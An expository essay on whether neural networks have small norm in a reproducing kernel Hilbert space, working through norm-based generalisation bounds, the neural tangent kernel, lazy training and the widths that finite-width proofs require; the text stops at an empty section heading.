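# Do neural networks have small norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space? What the neural tangent kernel establishes and what it does not

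## Kernel norms and generalisation

Kernel methods are machine-learning algorithms that predict the label of a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine, which rivalled neural networks at recognising handwriting in the 1990s. Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and gives each function in it a length, the RKHS norm. This norm is the basis for a theory of generalisation, meaning performance on data not used in training: a function with small norm that fits enough examples will very probably do well on new ones.

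Neural networks have no equally neat theory. Trained networks with millions or billions of weights usually generalise, but researchers still disagree about why. One proposal is that the functions they learn have small norm in some RKHS, so the kernel theory covers them too. Something close to this has been proved for very wide networks under a particular scaling, using the neural tangent kernel, but it is harder to say how much the theorem explains about other networks.

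### The puzzle of exact fit

The classical account of generalisation bounds the difference between test error and training error, typically by a quantity of order √(capacity/n), where n is the number of training examples and capacity measures how rich the set of candidate functions is. If capacity grows with the number of weights, the bound gives no guarantee for a network with more weights than examples. Statisticians therefore treated zero training error as a symptom of overfitting, a view that Belkin (2021), in the survey *Fit without fear*, recalls from a popular textbook.

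In practice, large networks often fit their training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict well. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) still opens with it as the phenomenon to be explained. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) showed that standard networks can also fit random labels, so the architecture alone does not prevent memorisation.

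Fitting n examples with M weights amounts to solving n equations in M unknowns. When M is much larger than n, there are usually infinitely many solutions that agree on every training example but differ elsewhere, so the training data can't be used to separate the good ones from the bad. Something about the training procedure must favour some solutions over others, and it must be a better measure of complexity than the number of weights. Belkin suggests preferring the smoothest function that fits the data, in some suitable sense of "smooth". An RKHS norm is one way to define smoothness precisely.

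### What the norm measures

A feature map φ sends each input x to a possibly infinite list of features, and the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ is the inner product of two such lists. A function k has this form exactly when it is symmetric and, for any finite set of inputs, the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive semi-definite, meaning that αᵀKα ≥ 0 for every vector α.

The RKHS consists of the functions that are linear in the features, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. Several vectors w can produce the same f, and the norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest one, a characterisation that Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, give alongside the more abstract definitions. The word "reproducing" refers to a convenient fact. Hold one input x fixed and let the other vary, and the kernel becomes a function k(x, ·) that itself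 belongs to the space. Its inner product with any f in the space is the value of f at x:

f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩

It follows that |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖·√k(x, x), and that |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖·ρ(x, x′), where ρ is the distance between inputs defined by the kernel, with ρ(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) (Sutherland, 2024, lecture notes, *Kernels*). So a function of small norm cannot give very different outputs for inputs that are close in this distance.

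A function's norm depends on the kernel as well as on the function. Sutherland gives the example of the kernel (xx′ + c)³ on the real numbers, where c is any positive constant. For every c, the space consists of all polynomials of degree at most 3. The function x³ always has norm 1, but raising c shrinks the norms of the lower-order terms. The function x, for example, has norm 1/(√3·c), which is 0.58 when c = 1 and 0.058 when c = 10.

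A second formula for the norm shows more directly what is cheap and what is expensive. Fix a distribution P for the inputs. Under mild conditions the kernel then has eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, and so on. These are functions that averaging against the kernel merely rescales: ∫ k(x, x′) eᵢ(x′) dP(x′) = λᵢ eᵢ(x), with the number λᵢ as the eigenvalue. They are orthogonal to one another and each has mean square 1. If f = Σ cᵢeᵢ, then

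‖f‖² = Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ

where the sum runs over the positive eigenvalues. A component along an eigenfunction with a tiny eigenvalue adds a great deal to the norm.

For inputs spread evenly round a circle, with θ the angle, consider the kernel k(θ, θ′) = 0.6 Σ cos(j(θ − θ′))/j², summed over integers j ≥ 1. Its eigenfunctions are √2·cos(jθ) and √2·sin(jθ), both with eigenvalue 0.3/j², and k(θ, θ) is about 0.99. The functions √2·cos θ and √2·cos(100θ) both have mean square 1 and the same maximum, but their kernel norms differ by a factor of 100. An eigenfunction's squared norm is the reciprocal of its eigenvalue, so √2·cos θ, with eigenvalue 0.3, has norm 1.8, and √2·cos(100θ), with eigenvalue 0.00003, has norm 183.

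Some functions have no finite norm. A square wave on the same circle, +1 on one half and −1 on the other, has coefficients that shrink like 1/j. Dividing their squares by eigenvalues that shrink like 1/j² gives terms that do not shrink, so the sum diverges. The square wave is therefore outside the space, although smooth functions in the space approximate it arbitrarily well in mean square. Whether a function is in the space is a separate question from whether its norm is small, and both matter for neural networks.

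Theorists can measure how close a function outside the RKHS comes to belonging to it. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) does this by replacing 1/λᵢ in the formula with 1/λᵢ raised to a power s. Setting s = 1 gives the RKHS, and s = 0 gives every function with finite mean square. The square wave belongs to the resulting space for any s below one half.

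Familiar kernels behave much as in the circle example. For the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖), on d-dimensional inputs, Bartolucci and colleagues note that the squared norm is comparable to the squared size of the function plus the squared size of its derivatives of order (d + 1)/2. This order is 1 when d = 1 and 50 when d = 99, so in high dimensions the norm measures a far stricter kind of smoothness than the everyday one.

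### The norm-based bound

Suppose k(x, x) is at most 1, and take a loss between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never changes by more than the prediction does. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every function of norm at most B satisfies

test loss − training loss ≤ 2B/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) developed risk bounds of this kind in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. The outline of the derivation below follows Sutherland (2025), *Rademacher Complexity*.

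Because nobody knows in advance which function training will pick, the proof bounds the largest gap between test and training loss over all functions with norm at most B. It first replaces the test loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples from the same distribution. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the difference between their losses but leaves the expected largest gap unchanged. The proof can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The expected largest gap is then at most twice the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of some function in the ball can correlate with random signs. The factor 2 comes from having two samples. Because the loss is 1-Lipschitz, a contraction lemma lets the proof replace the losses with the functions themselves.

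By the reproducing property, Σσᵢf(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with Σσᵢk(xᵢ, ·), so it is at most B times the norm of Σσᵢk(xᵢ, ·). The squared norm averages Σk(xᵢ, xᵢ), since the cross terms cancel on average under random signs, and this is at most n. The norm is therefore at most √n on average, and dividing by n bounds the complexity by B/√n. This controls the worst gap on average over draws of the data. Changing one example moves that gap by at most 1/n, so a concentration inequality extends the bound to nearly every draw by adding the confidence term.

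The bound does not depend on the number of weights or features, which makes it attractive for a network with more weights than data. It grows with B, however, so it is useful only when B is small. With n = 10,000, a norm of 10 gives a bound of 0.2, and the confidence term at δ = 0.05 adds only 0.012. A norm of 1,000 gives 20, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap above 1. Reducing that bound to 0.2 would take a hundred million examples. On the circle, the bound is 0.04 for the slow wave and 3.7 for the fast wave.

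A function's norm means very little without the scale of its outputs, since multiplying a classifier by ten multiplies its norm by ten and changes none of its decisions. For classification, the relevant quantity is the norm divided by the margin, which is the amount by which the output clears the decision threshold on the training examples. The bound appears in this form in lecture slides from Université Paris-Saclay.

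The bound is also only an upper limit, so a small norm guarantees a small gap, but a large norm is compatible with either a small gap or a large one. In *Learning bounds for ERM*, an MIT lecture, Rosasco derives a similar bound and remarks that in practice the error often does not grow as the bound suggests when the control on the norm is relaxed. According to course slides from the University of Washington, generalisation bounds of any kind rarely come out below 1 when calculated with real values.

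### The minimum-norm interpolant

If any functions in an RKHS pass exactly through the training data, one of them has the smallest norm. This minimum-norm interpolant has the form f(x) = Σαᵢk(xᵢ, x), with one coefficient per training example. To see why, note that any interpolant is the sum of a part built from the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and a part orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it adds to the norm without changing the fit. When the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is invertible, the coefficients are α = K⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels, and the squared norm is αᵀKα.

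Gradient descent finds this function even without an explicit penalty on the norm. In a model that is linear in its weights, every gradient step is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. Training that starts from zero therefore stays in the span of those vectors, and the only exact fit in that span is the one with minimum norm. In this case, at least, we can show why a training procedure favours one solution out of infinitely many.

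Adding weights can also make a model simpler, as measured by its norm. Belkin describes an experiment with random Fourier features on part of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model is in effect a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. As the number of features increases, the norm of the solution rises until there are just enough features to fit the data, then falls towards the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant for the Gaussian kernel. It falls because a larger set of functions contains more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them is lower. Test error peaks at the same number of features as the norm, then falls too.

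The smallest norm that fits the data can still be large. Suppose 10,000 inputs are evenly spaced around the circle and two neighbours have the labels +1 and −1. Their kernel distance ρ is about 0.034, so by the inequality above any function through both points has norm at least 58, which is enough to push the bound past 1. A single mislabelled example can produce such a pair, and so can a sharp border between two correctly labelled classes.

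Noisy labels can worsen generalisation itself, as well as the bound on it. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies interpolants with close to minimum norm in Sobolev spaces, which measure smoothness through derivatives and include the Laplace kernel's space. It proves under mild assumptions that, with noisy labels and a fixed number of input coordinates, the generalisation error of these interpolants stays above a positive constant however many training examples there are. Benign overfitting is possible when the inputs have far more coordinates than there are examples, and the intermediate cases are unresolved. A proof that networks find minimum-norm interpolants would therefore not be enough to show that they generalise well.

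### Why the kernel has to come first

Every function has small norm in some RKHS, so knowing that a trained network does tells us nothing about the network. If f is any function that is not zero everywhere, then k(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′) is a valid kernel. Course notes at Binghamton University use it as the base case for building more complicated kernels. Its feature map has a single feature, f(x), so the space contains only the multiples of f. The multiple w·f has norm |w|, so f has norm 1.

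Let f be a network that has memorised 10,000 random labels, with outputs between −1 and 1. Its norm under its own kernel is 1, and putting B = 1 into the bound gives a gap of 0.02, yet the network performs at chance on new data. The bound fails here because its proof requires the set of candidate functions to stay the same when examples are swapped between the two samples. A kernel built from the training data changes with the sample, and so does the ball. If f had been chosen before anyone saw the data, the bound would be correct, and unsurprising, because a one-parameter family has little room to overfit.

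The useful question therefore has to say where the kernel comes from, and researchers have asked it in three forms.

The most demanding version uses a fixed kernel, chosen before seeing the training data, such as the Gaussian, the Laplace, or the limit that the tangent kernel approaches as a network's width goes to infinity. The norm-based bound then applies unchanged. But that single kernel has to give a small norm to every function the network might learn, and it will not do so if the network learns the fast wave on the circle as readily as the slow one.

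One can instead use the network's own tangent kernel at initialisation. Its value at two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights. This kernel depends on the architecture and the random starting weights but not on the training labels, so the bound still holds once those weights are drawn. This choice of kernel has the strongest theorem behind it. As *Neural Tangent Kernels* (Sutherland, 2024) summarises it, a very wide network trained on the square loss, with suitable initialisation and a small learning rate, becomes equivalent to kernel regression. At finite width the equivalence is not exact, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) points to practical networks whose gradients change substantially during training.

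The remaining option is to derive the kernel from the trained network. It might be the tangent kernel at the final weights, or a kernel that uses the last hidden layer as its feature map, in which case the network's norm is at most the length of its output weights. Marshall (2023), a master's thesis, constructs a "neural feature kernel" to approximate an RKHS norm for a network. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* discusses a related kernel, Pedro Domingos's path kernel, which depends on the whole course of training. Small norms are easiest to obtain this way and least useful, because the one-function kernel is the extreme case of the same procedure. Such a kernel can still describe what training changed. To get a guarantee from it, one would have to account for how the kernel was learned, for instance by learning it on half the data and applying the bound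 to the other half.

### Which function has the small norm

Papers on this subject consider the norms of different functions, and a result about one may not apply to another. The length of the weight vector is not a norm of the network's function, as Rosasco points out in *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*. A ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights coming into the unit and halving those going out leaves the network's function unchanged, but generally changes the length of the weight vector.

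In the wide-network limit the output is linear in the movement of the weights. Write w₀ for the starting weights and w for the final ones. Belkin gives the formula

f(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + ⟨w − w₀, ∇f(w₀, x)⟩

The second term, the change since initialisation, is linear in the gradient features, so it lies in the space of the initial tangent kernel with norm at most ‖w − w₀‖. The formula does not guarantee this for the first term, the random initial network, which remains part of the trained network and may have a large norm or lie outside the space.

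The bound on the generalisation gap holds with B as the norm of the change alone, whatever the initial function was, provided that function did not depend on the training data. This is because adding the same fixed function to every function in a set leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, as Sutherland proves. (If k(x, x) exceeds 1, as it may for a tangent kernel, B must be multiplied by the root mean square of the feature lengths.) The initial function does matter for the claim that networks themselves have small norm, because gradient descent from a nonzero start finds the exact fit closest to the initial function, which is generally not the minimum-norm interpolant.

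Other results place the assumption on the target function, the true relation between inputs and labels. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove bounds for networks in the kernel regime on the condition that the target lies in the RKHS of the tangent kernel. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* assumes only that its targets lie somewhere on the graded scale below s = 1. When the labels contain no noise, the target fits the training data, so the minimum-norm interpolant can have no larger norm than the target. If the target has norm 10, for example, the learned function has norm at most 10 at any sample size. With noisy labels the target no longer fits the data, and this argument fails. Even without noise, a theorem about training cannot establish that the target has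 small norm, because that depends on the task and the kernel, such as how the rule that separates cats from dogs is measured under a given kernel.

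## Very wide networks as kernel regression

For one family of very wide networks, we can write down the trained function and its RKHS norm exactly. These networks have very many units in each hidden layer, and their weights and outputs follow a particular scaling as this width grows. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that gradient descent on such a network behaves like a kernel method, with a kernel that the architecture fixes in advance. The change that training makes to the function therefore lies in a known space, and we can compute its norm from the data, though whether that norm is small depends on the labels.

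### From gradient descent to a kernel

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w at input x, and let the training loss be half the sum of squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It moves the weights at the rate

dw/dt = −Σ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(w, xᵢ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The chain rule turns this into an equation for the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set. The output changes at the rate ⟨∇f(w, x), dw/dt⟩, so

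df(w, x)/dt = −Σ k_w(x, xᵢ) (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)

with k_w(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(w, x), ∇f(w, x′)⟩. This k_w is the tangent kernel at the weights w. If the output at a training point xᵢ is too high, training lowers the output at x in proportion to that error and to k_w(x, xᵢ). An input whose kernel value with xᵢ is zero is unaffected by the error there.

The equation holds for any differentiable network of any width. Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes whenever the weights do. This makes the equation hard to use on its own. Sutherland compares the equation with gradient descent performed directly on a function in an RKHS, without weights. That procedure obeys the same equation, except that the kernel is fixed. A network therefore trains exactly like a kernel method while its tangent kernel stays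 fixed.

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about fully connected networks as their widths go to infinity. The first is that the tangent kernel at initialisation converges to a non-random limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The second is that the kernel stays at that limit over any training period in which the accumulated error remains bounded. In their proofs, they take the layers to infinite width one after another and assume that the activation function has a bounded second derivative, although they suggest that this smoothness is assumed for convenience.

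The first theorem is a law of large numbers. In a network with one hidden layer, the tangent kernel is an average of independent contributions, one per hidden unit, so it settles down as the units multiply. For ReLU units, with unit-length inputs and only the first layer trained, the limit is

k(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π)

where θ is the angle between the inputs. The kernel is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Deeper networks have a kernel that Jacot and colleagues build up layer by layer:

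Θ_(l+1)(x, x′) = Θ_l(x, x′) · Σ̇_(l+1)(x, x′) + Σ_(l+1)(x, x′)

Here Θ_l is the tangent kernel of a network with l layers. The last term comes from training the top layer and is the covariance of the random network's outputs at x and x′. The product comes from training the layers below, and its factor Σ̇ is the average product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs. Sutherland's notes cite later work that extends the convergence at initialisation to convolutional networks and attention.

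### Why the kernel stays constant

The second theorem is more surprising, since training obviously changes the weights. Belkin explains it with a network simple enough to work out by hand. It takes a single number x as input and has m hidden units:

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

The activation function σ is smooth, the output weights vᵢ are fixed at +1 or −1, and training changes only the wᵢ. The gradient has m entries of the form vᵢxσ′(wᵢx)/√m. Each is of order 1/√m, so the sum of their squares, and therefore the gradient's length, is of order 1.

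As the network widens, the slope of f keeps its size while its curvature shrinks to zero. Each weight affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is zero off the diagonal, and its diagonal entries are vᵢx²σ″(wᵢx)/√m. The curvature in any direction is at most the largest of these entries in absolute value, which is of order 1/√m.

Suppose there are 10,000 hidden units, x = 1, and the slopes and second derivatives of σ are close to 1. If each weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, then to first order each unit adds 0.0001 to the output, for a total of 1. The second-order corrections are at most 0.0000005 per unit, or 0.005 in total. Together, these small movements change the output a lot but barely change the gradient.

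More generally, if |x| and |σ″| are at most 1, the network differs from its linear approximation by at most R²/(2√m) within distance R of the starting weights. In deep networks the Hessian is no longer diagonal, but *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that its size still falls like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, when the output layer is linear. The paper also proves that a tangent kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its weights. Whether the kernel is constant therefore depends on the model, and the training procedure matters only because it determines how far the weights move.

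That distance does not shrink as the network widens. To correct an error at x, the weights must move at least |f(w₀, x) − y| divided by the largest gradient length along their path, and both quantities are of order 1. In the example, 10,000 weights each move by 0.01, so the weight vector moves a Euclidean distance of 1. The common statement that "the weights barely move" is therefore true of individual weights but not of the weight vector.

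### The trained function and its norm

With a constant kernel, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training points, u the vector of the network's outputs at those points, and y the vector of labels. Then du/dt = −K(u − y). The component of the error u − y along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so training removes error much faster along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than along those with small ones.

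Write f₀(x) for the starting function, f₀ for the vector of its values at the training points, and k(x) for the vector of kernel values between x and those points. After training for time t, the output at x is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀)

and as t goes to infinity it approaches

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

The second term is the minimum-norm interpolant of y − f₀, the errors that the starting function left to be corrected. Its squared norm is

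(y − f₀)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

In the linear model, this is also the squared distance the weights move. The norm rises steadily towards its final value during training, so stopping early gives a smaller norm and an inexact fit.

Halverson notes that the starting function f₀(x) averages to zero over random initialisations, so the average trained network is the minimum-norm interpolant of the labels themselves. A single trained network differs from this interpolant by a random function that is zero at the training points but not elsewhere. Mirrored initialisation removes this difference by starting from the difference of two identical random networks, which makes f₀ zero everywhere.

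Two training points are enough to show what determines the norm. Suppose the network starts at zero and

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

so that K⁻¹ = (4/3)·[[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]]. For labels (1, 1) the squared norm is 4/3, and for labels (1, −1) it is 4. The architecture, inputs and kernel are the same in both cases, and both fits are exact. The difference comes from the eigenvalues of K, which are 1.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). Both label vectors have squared length 2, and dividing by the eigenvalue gives 4/3 and 4. The second pattern also takes three times as long to learn.

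The contrast grows as the inputs move closer together. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.99, fitting equal labels requires a squared norm of about 1, and fitting opposite labels requires 200. The norm of the change also depends on the starting outputs. With the original K and labels (1, 1), starting from (0.5, −0.5) instead of zero raises its square from 4/3 to 7/3, because training also has to remove the initial difference between the two outputs.

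With n training points, the squared norm is Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ, where cᵢ is the component of y − f₀ along the i-th eigenvector of K. Suppose again that the network starts at zero and that every k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is 1. If the labels are independent coin flips between +1 and −1, the average squared norm is the sum of the 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n, so the sum of their reciprocals is at least n. The norm therefore grows at least as fast as √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator of the norm-based bound. More random labels never make the bound informative, which is correct because such labels give no information about new data. The bound can improve with more data only if the labels lie mainly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

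### A bound that depends on the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about networks of finite width. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained only the first layer, and used unit-length inputs and labels between −1 and 1. Let H be the matrix of limiting kernel values between the training inputs, computed from the formula with θ above. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz and zero for a perfect prediction, the test loss after enough training is, with high probability, at most

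√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n)

plus a smaller term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n), where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

The main term is the usual norm-based bound, which is 2B/√n for a kernel with k(x, x) at most 1. Here k(x, x) is 1/2, so the bound becomes 2B/√(2n), and substituting B² = yᵀH⁻¹y gives the expression above. The training loss does not appear because it is practically zero.

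The proof first compares gradient descent with the corresponding linear model to show that the weights end up within about √(yᵀH⁻¹y) of where they began. It then bounds the Rademacher complexity of all networks within distance B of the starting weights by roughly B/√(2n). This bound holds for every B simultaneously, which is necessary because B depends on the labels.

One can compute the bound before training from the inputs and labels alone. Arora and colleagues did this for pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. They found that the eigenvalues of H fall off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all of them. When they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, the bound rose, and the test error followed nearly the same trend.

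The eigenvectors also explain training speed. Zhang and colleagues had observed that networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones, as the theory predicts for labels with large components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. When Arora and colleagues constructed the worst case, labels that follow the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, training was extremely slow.

These results are good evidence that the kernel norm measures something relevant about labels, but weaker evidence that it explains generalisation in ordinary networks. The experiments covered two-class problems and a shallow network, and matching a trend is weaker evidence than matching the size of the error.

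The same paper identifies target functions for which the norm stays bounded as the number of examples grows. If the labels are α(β·x)^p for a fixed vector β, with p equal to 1 or any even number, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|·‖β‖^p. For a linear target with α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the norm is at most 3, and with 10,000 examples the main term is at most 0.042. For the tenth power, the main term is at most 0.42. If ‖β‖ is 2, the bound on the norm for the tenth power rises from 30 to about 31,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful with 10,000 examples. The result also covers sums of such functions, with their bounds added together.

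A later bound by Cao and Gu covers deeper networks, with depth L, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives the bound's order as L√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), so the labels enter in the same way and the guarantee weakens with depth.

### What the result requires

The first requirement concerns the scale of the model's output. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) show that almost any differentiable model has a constant tangent kernel during training if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. They call this behaviour lazy training and argue that it is not specific to neural networks or to large width.

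A model with one weight is enough to see this. Let the output be α(w² − 1), starting at w = 1, with a target of 3. If α = 1, training must bring w to 2. The gradient doubles on the way and the tangent kernel, which is its square, quadruples. If α = 100, w only has to reach 1.015, and the kernel grows by 3%. Chizat and colleagues measure laziness by the quantity

(initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the gradient)²

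which is 1.5 in the first case and 0.015 in the second. A value far below 1 is sufficient for lazy training under the squared loss, though not necessary.

Suppose the output of a network with one hidden layer of m units is s times the sum over the units. The gradient then has length of order s√m and the second derivative is of order s, so the ratio of the second derivative to the squared gradient is of order 1/(sm). If s = 1/√m, this ratio is of order 1/√m and vanishes as the network widens, but if s = 1/m, it stays of order 1 and the argument for a constant kernel fails at every width.

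Networks with the 1/m factor have their own infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how individual units in this limit move substantially and come to respond to different features of the data. Halverson derives scalings that allow the same behavior in deep networks. Infinite width alone therefore doesn't turn a network into a kernel method.

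Liu and colleagues dispute that lazy training explains the original theorem. They argue that multiplying the output by a large factor makes the required change small relative to the model's scale, and that this relies on the output starting at zero. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the initial output and error are both of order 1, and the curvature vanishes as the width grows. Their argument is correct, but Chizat and colleagues' treatment of two-layer networks also relies on the ratio above, so the two papers disagree about the explanation more than about the mathematics. The 1/m case fits both accounts. Such a network becomes linear within any fixed distance of its starting weights, but its gradient is so small that training has to move the weights further than any fixed distance.

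The loss affects whether the weights stay in the region where the model is nearly linear. With the squared loss, the weights of a wide enough network stop at an exact fit inside this region. Belkin notes that this is not generally true of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can always reduce its cross-entropy by making its outputs larger, so the weights eventually leave any fixed region. Chizat and colleagues prove that lazy training holds for general smooth losses over a fixed period, but the constants in their result grow exponentially with the length of the period.

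Gradient flow also assumes an infinitesimal learning rate. In the linear model, a step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the error grows if η exceeds 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size. The proof by Arora and colleagues assumes much smaller steps, of order λ₀/n², but ordinary training often uses large steps. Huang and Deng review findings that, under gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises until it reaches about 2/η. In a linear model with squared loss this curvature is constant, so its rise is a sign that the kernel is changing.

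If a nonlinear function φ is applied to the output, the tangent kernel does not stay constant, however wide the network is. With output φ(f) instead of f, the Hessian gains a term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, which is of order 1 because the gradient is. The new tangent kernel is φ′(f(x))·φ′(f(x′)) times the old one. If φ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability, then as an output rises from 0.5 to 0.95, φ′ falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and the kernel's value for that input with itself falls by a factor of about 28.

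In this case, only the network's final output falls outside the theorem. The inner function f is still nearly linear in the weights, so if φ can output every label, training still finds the minimum-norm correction that gives f the required values. Liu and colleagues also construct wide networks with nonlinear outputs whose tangent kernels change substantially during training. Gradient descent provably fits these networks to the data, so successful training is not evidence of a constant kernel.

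A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network has a similar effect, even if that layer is linear. The layers above it compute a nonlinear function of a few numbers, and training changes those numbers by amounts of order 1. A wide network stays linear in its parameters because training makes small changes in many units, and a narrow layer has too few units for this.

Finally, K must be invertible, or some labels will have no exact fit. For the ReLU kernel above, K is invertible if no two inputs are parallel. Jacot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for deeper networks with inputs on the unit sphere, if the activation function is not a polynomial. But an invertible matrix can still have very small eigenvalues, which increase both the norm and the width needed for the proofs.

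### How wide the network has to be

Unlike a theorem about infinite width, finite-width versions specify a width that is enough, but that width is enormous. In the paper by Arora and colleagues, the basic guarantee that training reaches zero error requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, multiplied by factors that depend on the scale of the starting weights and the probability of failure. For 1,000 training examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. The guarantee that tracks the error throughout training requires n⁷ instead of n⁶.

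The constants in such statements are usually hidden, but *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives them explicitly and proves convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The network has one hidden layer, a smooth bounded activation function, a 1/√m output factor, mirrored initialisation and biases that stay fixed during training. If λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix and the network is wide enough, then with high probability the squared training error is at most ‖y‖²e^(−λ₀t/2) at every time t.

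For tanh units and 16 random training points in 8 dimensions, "wide enough" means 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for the median of ten sets of inputs and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ for the worst. For 32 points in 16 dimensions, the corresponding widths are 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. Zhu's network for 16 points would have more than 20,000 trillion weights, whereas Halverson puts the number in the strongest current models in the trillions.

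Almost all of this width is needed to keep the kernel close to its starting value during training. The width required for this grows like n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴. With 16 labels of size 1 and an eigenvalue of about 0.05, that expression is roughly 10¹⁰, and constants multiply it by several hundred thousand. Making the random initial kernel close enough to its limit requires far less width, about 2 × 10⁸ units in the theorem as stated. Zhu estimates that a sharper measure of the randomness, which the full theorem does not yet use, would reduce this to about a million units.

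All these widths are sufficient for the result, but narrower networks may behave the same way. The widths are large partly because of the method of proof, as two bounds in Sutherland's notes illustrate. Both limit the difference between a network with one hidden layer and its linear approximation when the weights move a distance of 1, for inputs of length at most 1. The bound for ReLU units needs about 1.7 billion units to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 with 99% probability. Rounding off the corner of the ReLU, so that its second derivative is at most 10, changes its value by less than 0.02 anywhere. The bound for smooth units then applies, and 2,500 units are enough.

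The labels also affect the required width. In Belkin's example the departure from linearity was at most R²/(2√m), and in the linear model R² is the squared norm of the learned change. Keeping this bound at or below 0.1 takes 45 units when the squared norm is 4/3, 400 when it is 4, and a million when it is 200. These widths are only a rough guide, because R is calculated for the linear model and not proved for the network. But they suggest that networks leave the kernel regime soonest on tasks where the kernel norm is large, which are also the tasks where the norm-based bound is weakest.

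In small experiments, the regime appears at much smaller widths. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks on a simple function of two inputs for 200 steps. The tangent kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. In another test, with four training points on a circle, networks of width 50 produced a spread of functions close to the infinite-width prediction. These tasks are very easy, and practical networks, which are trained on harder ones, can differ measurably from their kernels.

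## Whether a randomly initialised network lies in the space

In the kernel regime, the trained network is its random initial function plus a correction that lies in the tangent kernel's space, so the trained network lies in that space only if the initial function does. For ReLU networks whose inputs vary in two or more dimensions, the initial function lies outside the limiting kernel's space. It lies in the space of the network's own empirical tangent kernel, but its norm there grows without limit as the network widens.

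### What the space contains

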